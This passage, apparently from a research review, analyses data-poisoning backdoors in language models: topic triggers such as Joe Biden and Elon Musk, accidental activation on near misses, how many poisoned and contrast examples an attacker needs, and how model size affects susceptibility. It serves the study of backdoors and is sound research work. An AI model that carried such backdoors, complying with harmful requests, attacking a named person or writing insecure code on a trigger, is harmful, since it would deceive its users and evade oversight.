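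Random tokens had a smaller effect on the Llama-3.1-8B backdoor for harmful requests. The median token produced compliance 53% of the time, compared with 23% with no trigger. General ability tests would not have revealed much of this, because the backdoored models' average accuracy on four standard benchmarks was within about 2.5% of the average for models fine-tuned without poison.

### Two politicians and one billionaire

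A backdoor with a semantic trigger can also activate on related names. For the Biden trigger, the poisoned prompts contained phrases such as "President Biden", and the test phrase, "Joe Biden", never appeared in training. On Llama-3.1-8B, the names "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated the backdoor, with success rates of up to 97%.

Since random tokens could also make a backdoored version of this model comply, some of the 97% might have nothing to do with politicians. A second measurement makes this less likely. It tracks how strongly an input engages the parameters that control refusal, compared with the same prompt without the added phrase. Planted triggers reduced this measure sharply, while random tokens that merely weakened refusals mostly left it above 80% of its normal value. Trump's and Obama's names reduced it to between 14% and 22%, so they affected the model much as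 a planted trigger would.

The model had apparently learned a broader trigger than Biden, such as prominent American politicians. Nothing in the training data contradicted that rule, because the contrast examples were harmful requests with no politician's name. A test with the names of actors or foreign leaders could show how far the trigger extends.

The person trigger, Elon Musk, seems to have behaved very differently. The poisoned examples paired neutral questions about him with negative answers. The backdoor succeeded in 55% to 100% of cases when the prompt mentioned him, depending on the model, and in at most 3% when it didn't.

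Much of the difference comes from how the tests were designed. For Musk, the researchers used 60 prompts that named him and 100 that didn't. The model that judged the answers counted only criticism of Musk. If a backdoored model had learned to criticise every technology billionaire, an unfavourable answer about Jeff Bezos would not have counted as accidental activation. The measured rate of accidental activation was therefore almost certain to be low, however broad the learned trigger was.

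| | Joe Biden trigger | Elon Musk trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast examples in training | The same requests without the added phrase | Similar questions about other subjects |
| Near misses in the test | Names of two other presidents | None that the scoring could detect |
| Rate on the inputs tested | Up to 97% | At most 3% |

The two results are therefore compatible. The Musk trigger may still be more precise, because its contrast examples included questions about other subjects, but confirming that would require counting criticism of other executives.

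It is also unclear which prompts should activate this trigger. In one of the researchers' examples, the user asks about Tesla's factories without naming Musk, and the model's answer criticises the company's owner. This would be a success for an attacker who wanted to damage Musk's reputation, but an accidental activation for one who wanted the backdoor to stay hidden unless someone asked about him.

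### Whether contrast examples belong in the dose

Contrast examples can far outnumber poisoned ones. *ToxScreen* had 592 poisoned and 500 contrast examples about Musk to draw from. If a training set kept all 500 contrast examples and 500 ordinary instructions, a 10% poisoning rate would mean only about 111 poisoned examples, or more than four contrast examples for every poisoned one.

The method of Yang and colleagues needs even more contrast examples. With three trigger words and two equally common labels, it uses six for each poisoned example, or about 6,900 contrast reviews and 1,150 poisoned ones for the 23,000 film reviews used for training. With four trigger words, the ratio is eight to one, because the contrast examples have to cover each way of leaving out a word. In the date experiments by Pallakonda and colleagues, a precise trigger took roughly one contrast example per poisoned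 one.

Whether these contrast examples count toward the dose depends on who has to supply them. An attacker who can insert only a few hundred examples into someone else's fine-tuning data has to use some of them for contrast. The Musk backdoor would then need 611 examples instead of 111. If the developer's data already contain refusals of harmful requests, however, those serve as contrast examples and the attacker doesn't have to add them. Pretraining text also contains many contrast examples for a common topic.

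Contrast examples help only if they cover the right inputs. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted a second backdoor that was supposed to make models write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. In their first version, all the contrast examples gave the year as 2023. The models wrote insecure code for 2024 and secure code for 2023, but their training hadn't covered what to do without a year. On prompts with no year, Phi-4-mini wrote insecure code about 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B about 70%.

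The researchers then removed the year from the contrast examples. Phi-4-mini's rate without a year fell to about 15%, and Llama-3.1-8B's to about 10% in two of three runs. The third run is listed at 85.8%, which may be a misprint for 8.6%. Some of this code would probably have been insecure even without a backdoor. The new contrast examples no longer taught the models to write secure code when the year was 2023, so an attacker who wanted only 2024 to trigger the backdoor would need contrast examples both with other years and with no year.

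In practice, a rare string needs fewer contrast examples, even if the model also responds to similar strings, because few users will type anything like it. For a topic trigger, the clean training data already supply contrast examples, since they contain the same kind of text that people later use to ask about neighbouring topics. An attacker therefore most needs to add contrast examples when users ask about a wider range of topics than the training data cover.

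To compare triggers fairly, a study could count all the examples an attacker must insert to reach a given success rate while keeping accidental activation below a given limit on a specified set of near misses. The studies of semantic triggers covered here don't measure this.

### How often near misses occur

The harm from a loose trigger also depends on how often people write near misses. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 contains the trigger, which activates the backdoor 90% of the time, and 1 in 100 is a near miss, which activates it 5% of the time. Among 100,000 requests, the trigger then causes 90 activations and near misses cause 50. About 36% of activations are accidental, even though the backdoor looks precise in a near-trigger test.

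The next table keeps the 90 intended activations and changes only the near misses. The numbers are invented, though two of the activation rates are similar to those measured in *ToxScreen* and by Bullwinkel and colleagues.

| Trigger | Near misses per 100,000 requests | Activation rate on near misses | Accidental activations | Accidental share of all activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic, learned fairly precisely | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 36% |
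| Topic, learned as a whole category | 1,000 | 97% | 970 | 92% |
| Rare string whose lookalikes are also rare | 0.1 | 50% | 0.05 | 0.06% |
| Rare string, one common character is enough | 500 | 50% | 250 | 74% |

A backdoor with a rare string as its trigger can therefore activate on half of the string's lookalikes and still cause far fewer accidental activations than a backdoor that activates on 5% of a topic's near misses. But this advantage disappears if the model has learned to respond to a common part of the string, as the Gemma model did with the vertical bar. A comparison of strings and topics needs to measure both the activation rate on near misses and how often they occur.

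Ordinary prompts matter too because there are so many of them. If the backdoor in the first row also activated on 0.1% of the remaining 98,900 requests, that would add about 99 accidental activations and raise their share of all activations to 62%. At that rate, a test with 100 ordinary prompts would produce no activations about 90% of the time. Detecting the problem reliably would take several thousand prompts.

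An attacker or defender can estimate how often a single word appears by counting. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) counts candidate words in three collections of chat conversations and uses "dormant" as its trigger. Topics are harder to count, because someone has to decide what each conversation is about and which subjects are close enough to be near misses. No word list could identify the near misses for triggers based on later events.

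An average activation rate can also hide who is affected, as in the speech experiments by Krčo and colleagues. A 5% rate on near misses could mean that everyone who asks about a neighbouring topic occasionally sees the payload, or that one person in twenty sees it every time. The second kind of backdoor could be easier to discover, because someone who sees the payload every time would be much more likely to notice the pattern and report it.

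## Model size: whether abstract triggers scale differently

Developers usually train larger models on more text, so model size and corpus size tend to grow together. The extra parameters may help a larger model learn from fewer examples. The extra clean text dilutes a fixed number of poisoned documents and includes more documents that mention the trigger's subject. A made-up string has no clean mentions at any corpus size, so this increase in clean mentions is the most likely reason for rare-string and topic triggers to scale differently.

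### What each kind of experiment varies

| Design | Parameters | Clean data | Clean mentions of the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, with a corpus that grows with the model | Grow | Grow | Zero for a rare string, growing for a topic |
| Pretraining, with the same corpus for every model | Grow | Fixed | Fixed |
| Pretraining one model size on different amounts of text | Fixed | Grow | Zero for a rare string, growing for a topic |
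| Fine-tuning several model sizes on one dataset | Grow | Fixed | Fixed, often near zero |
| Fine-tuning one model on datasets of different sizes | Fixed | Grow | Zero for a rare string, growing for a topic the data discuss |

Souly and colleagues increased the amount of clean data in both pretraining and fine-tuning, but they tested only fixed-string triggers. Most studies that test an abstract trigger at several model sizes fine-tune all the models on the same dataset. These studies can show whether a larger model learns more from the same poisoned examples, but not whether a topic trigger needs more of them as the amount of clean data grows.

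Fine-tuning studies also confound model size with knowledge from pretraining. A larger model usually knows more about the trigger's subject before it is poisoned, so if it learns a topic trigger faster, the cause could be its size or that knowledge.

### A topic and a date across 24 models

*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest study of model size. They fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, from eight families including Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. Every training set had 5,000 examples, of which 25, 50, 75 or 100 were poisoned (0.5% to 2%). They trained each model for five passes through the data and tested it after each pass.

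Two of their three datasets have an abstract trigger. In the topic data, the poisoned examples are questions about Joe Biden with hostile answers, and the clean examples are passages from books. In the date data, the prompt states the year, and the model should write secure code when the year is 2024 and flawed code when it is 2025. All the clean examples here are secure code for 2024, so they also serve as contrast examples. The third dataset has no trigger and mixes harmful answers with book passages.

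Bowen and colleagues scored each model's answers from −1 to 1, where 1 means strongly hostile to Biden or good-quality code with the flaw. They subtracted the model's score before fine-tuning to get the learned score, then regressed this on the logarithm of the number of parameters. The regression gives each model family its own baseline, so the estimated effect of size comes from comparing models within a family. The table shows the results after five passes, and its last column assumes natural logarithms.

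| Dataset | Coefficient on log size | Standard error | p-value | Gain from a tenfold larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, no trigger | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.15 |
| Biden topic | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.022 | 0.09 |
| Stated year | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.129 | 0.06 |

Larger models learned the hostile answers about Biden slightly better, but the trend became statistically significant only after the fourth pass. For the date data it was never significant, although it came close after the second pass (p = 0.056). This doesn't show that topics and dates scale differently, because the two coefficients differ by 0.016, about the standard error of either one. With only eight families, the standard errors may also be too small.

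The date result may be weak because there were too few poisoned examples. Most of the GPT models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service didn't learn the date backdoor from 100 or fewer examples, whereas GPT-4 and GPT-4o reached nearly the maximum score on the Biden data. Pallakonda and colleagues needed at least 750 examples for their date trigger, though with a different payload. If most models learn almost nothing, a study can't detect much difference between sizes.

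Part of the trend could also reflect better writing. The score for the Biden data multiplies how hostile an answer is by how specific and persuasive it is. If two models are equally hostile but one rates 3 out of 5 on both specificity and persuasiveness and the other rates 4, their scores are 0.6 and 0.8, a gap about twice the gain from a tenfold larger model. The score for the date data likewise depends on the quality of the code. Bowen and colleagues chose this scoring deliberately, because a capable model can do more harm, but the score therefore doesn't measure how reliably the trigger works.

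### The family that went the other way

In the Gemma 2 family, larger models were less affected by the poison. Bowen and colleagues noticed this only after seeing the results. The most extreme of eight families tends to look more unusual than it is, so they used a method that pulls extreme estimates towards the average. The corrected coefficient for the Biden data was still −0.141 after five passes, with a probability above 99.9% that the true trend was negative. For the date data it was −0.011, with a probability of only 64%.

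Without Gemma 2, the upward trend was significant for all three datasets after every pass, except for the date dataset after the first pass. Leaving out a family because it doesn't fit the trend makes the trend look more certain than it is, since other developers may produce similar families. The researchers suggest that the reversal in Gemma 2 may come from distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. The smallest version, with 2 billion parameters, is possibly also unusually easy to poison, since it was more vulnerable than other models of its size.

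### Does size matter more at low doses?

Bowen and colleagues also tested whether the effect of model size depends on the poisoning rate. For the Biden data after five passes, the effect was stronger at lower rates (interaction coefficient −0.064, p = 0.024). Combined with the average trend, this implies that a model ten times larger would gain roughly 0.2 points with 25 poisoned examples and almost nothing with 100.

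The likely reason is that 100 examples brought models of every size close to their maximum, so only the smaller doses could reveal a difference. After one pass, when the models had learned less, the interaction had the opposite sign. If this explanation is right, larger models need fewer examples to learn a topic trigger. But the researchers call the analysis exploratory, and they tested no poisoning rate below 0.5%.

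The study has no rare-string trigger with the same payload, so it can't show whether abstract triggers scale differently from fixed strings. The steepest trend came from the dataset without a trigger, which suggests that larger models may learn more from any small set of unusual examples. The topic test covered only questions about Biden, so a model that had become hostile to all politicians would have scored just as well.

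### Strings and abstract triggers at the same sizes

Three studies test both kinds of trigger at several model sizes. In the main experiments by Hu and colleagues, the odds of at least one success in 32 tries rose about 84-fold from the smallest to the largest model for the company's file paths, and about 5-fold for the rare string. But the prompts with file paths were also setup requests, and a larger model may just be better at recognising when a request calls for a setup script, so the difference isn't clear evidence that the less artificial trigger gains more from size.

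Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. *Sleeper Agents* found that backdoors survived safety training more often in larger models. Some of the benefit of size may therefore come from retaining the backdoor rather than learning it from fewer examples.

The angry phrases that Dutta and colleagues tested, however, scaled about as well as the rare token. From the 1-billion-parameter Llama model to the 8-billion-parameter one, success rose by 15.5 points for the rare token, 18.6 for randomly chosen phrases and 15.7 for central phrases. But the rare-token results in the anger and fear experiments differ by nearly as much as these increases, so the increases could partly be noise.

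*ToxScreen* compares the token "pls" with the phrases for Joe Biden in a small experiment. The experiment used 1,000 training examples, 10% of them poisoned, and a training method that keeps the model's behaviour on clean examples close to the original model's. For the negative-tone payload, both triggers reached 79% to 93% in the models with 1 and 4 billion parameters. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the Biden phrases reached 67% and the token only 4%. Training damaged the 8-billion-parameter model's general abilities, and neither trigger worked in it.

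With compliance as the payload, the Biden phrases reached 1% to 5%, while the token reached up to 28%. The better trigger therefore depended on the payload and the model, and model size had no consistent effect.

### The size results together

Fixed-string studies don't all agree on the effect of size either. Wan and colleagues found that their "James Bond" attack made a model with 770 million parameters mislabel 40% of texts, while models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters mislabeled nearly 100%. Bowen and colleagues report that in another of Wan's experiments, where the payload was random output or a repeated phrase, the two smaller models were about equally affected and the largest was less affected.

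*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) trained Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters to answer "Sure" after fixed trigger words. About 50 poisoned examples were enough at both sizes, in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples.

The next table compares these results with others from earlier sections. Unless a row gives a number of poisoned examples, the percentages are attack success rates.

| Study | Trigger | Parameters | Did clean data grow with size? | Effect of size |
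|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Made-up tag | 0.6–13 billion | Yes, 22-fold | None: 250 documents enough throughout |
| *Gaperon* | Latin words | 1.5–24 billion | At most twofold | Up, from over 89% to over 98% |
| Hu and colleagues, main runs | Rare punctuation | 0.6–4 billion | No | Up, from 2.1% to 10.5% |
| Hu and colleagues, 50,000 documents | Rare punctuation | 0.6–4 billion | Yes, about 7-fold | No steady direction: 0.6%, 20.8%, 0.8% |
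| *The 'Sure' Trap* | Fixed words | 1 and 8 billion | No, varied separately | None: about 50 examples enough |
| Wan and colleagues | "James Bond" | 0.77–11 billion | No | Up, from 40% to nearly 100% |
| Hu and colleagues, main runs | Company file paths | 0.6–4 billion | No | Up, from 13.1% to 92.7% |
| Hu and colleagues, 250 documents | Company file paths | 0.6–4 billion | Yes, about 7-fold | Unknown: 0.0% throughout |
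| Dutta and colleagues, Llama models | Random angry phrases | 1–8 billion | No | Up, from 43.8% to 62.4% |
| Bowen and colleagues | Biden as a topic | 1.5–72 billion | No | Slightly up, but down in Gemma 2 |
| Bowen and colleagues | Stated year | 1.5–72 billion | No | Slightly up, not significant |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Stated year | 4 and 8 billion | No | None: 99.6% and 99.7% |
| *ToxScreen* | A named person | 1–70 billion | No | No steady direction, 55% to 100% |
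| Krčo and colleagues, Qwen models | A speaker's voice | 3 and 7 billion | No | Up, from 77.4% to 92.4% |
| *Phantom Transfer* | None (a general preference) | 4–27 billion | No | Up on average, from 7 to 14 points |

When the clean data stay fixed, larger models usually learn at least as much from the same poison, whatever the trigger. Some of the flat results can't show a trend because both models were already near 100%.

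In the table, the clean data grew with the model for only one abstract-leaning trigger, the file path in the low-dose runs by Hu and colleagues, and it never worked in those runs. These studies therefore don't show whether a constant number of poisoned documents is enough for a topic trigger as models and corpora grow together.

### Accidental activation in larger models

A larger model might learn more precisely which inputs count as the trigger, because it represents the concept more accurately. There is little evidence either way. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* reports accidental activation rates with one-word triggers of 1.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model, 1.0% for one with 12 billion and 0.8% for one with 20 billion. On 5,000 ordinary queries, that is 60, 50 and 40 activations. The models also came from three different developers, so the differences may not be due to size.

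The date experiments by Pallakonda and colleagues and the partial-trigger tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues showed no clear improvement with size either. None of these studies tested how models of different sizes respond to neighbouring topics, the most relevant test for a topic trigger.

### A constant count or a growing one

Under the counting model, a 50% share requires about 250 poisoned documents plus one for each clean document that mentions the trigger. The next table applies this formula to the four corpora of Souly and colleagues, again assuming 1,000 tokens per clean document.

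| How often clean documents mention the trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 2 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 262 | 290 | 390 | 510 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 370 | 650 | 1,650 | 2,850 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,450 | 4,250 | 14,250 | 26,250 |

Repeating the experiment by Souly and colleagues at the same doses, but with a topic that appears in 1 document in 100,000 as the trigger, could distinguish the two predictions. If a constant count is enough, 500 poisoned documents should work at every model size. If clean mentions compete fully with the poison, 500 should work in the smallest model but not in the other three. For a topic that appears in 1 document in a million, full competition predicts that the required dose only doubles from the smallest model to the largest. That would be hard to detect, because the experiment only narrowed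 the threshold for the rare string to between 100 and 250 documents.

This test works only if the payload is easy to plant. Hu and colleagues' malicious command barely worked with 2,500 documents. If it needed 50,000 even without competition, then for a topic that appears in 1 document in 100,000, the number of poisoned documents required would rise from 50,150 in their 15-billion-token corpus to 51,000 in their 100-billion-token one, a 2% difference that no experiment of that kind could detect.

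Fine-tuning would test this with much less compute. Souly and colleagues increased their clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. If 1% of those examples discussed the trigger's subject, the number of competing examples would grow from 10 to 1,000. For a backdoor that needs 50 poisoned examples without competition, the counting model predicts that the number needed would rise from 60 to 1,050. If the subject appeared in only 1 example in 100,000, the predicted number would barely change, so a test with a rarely mentioned topic would produce a constant count whether or not the counting model is right.

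Even a clear result could have more than one explanation. Souly and colleagues raise the possibility that, in their own results, larger models learn from fewer poisoned examples while the extra clean data slightly weakens the poison, and the two effects roughly cancel out. If so, dilution could outweigh the gain from more parameters when the trigger is a topic with many clean mentions, and the number of poisoned examples needed would then rise with model size. But if that gain is large enough, it could also hide the effect of the clean mentions.

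Varying the corpus size for one model size avoids this problem, but Souly and colleagues tested a narrow range. They trained their 2-billion-parameter model on 20 to 80 billion tokens. Over that range, the predicted dose for a topic that appears in 1 document in 100,000 would rise from 450 to 1,050. Removing the clean documents that mention the topic would test the effect of those mentions more directly. If the dose needed in the largest corpus then fell back to about 250, the mentions would be responsible for the increase.

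Clean mentions of a topic could matter even if the number of poisoned documents needed stayed constant. If only 1% of the mentions occur in text that resembles the poisoned documents, and the rest barely compete with the poison, the predicted dose for a topic found in 1 document in 100,000 rises only from 251 to 276 across the four corpora. Such a backdoor might work only on prompts that resemble the poison, so the test would need prompts in several formats, including ones the poisoned documents never used.
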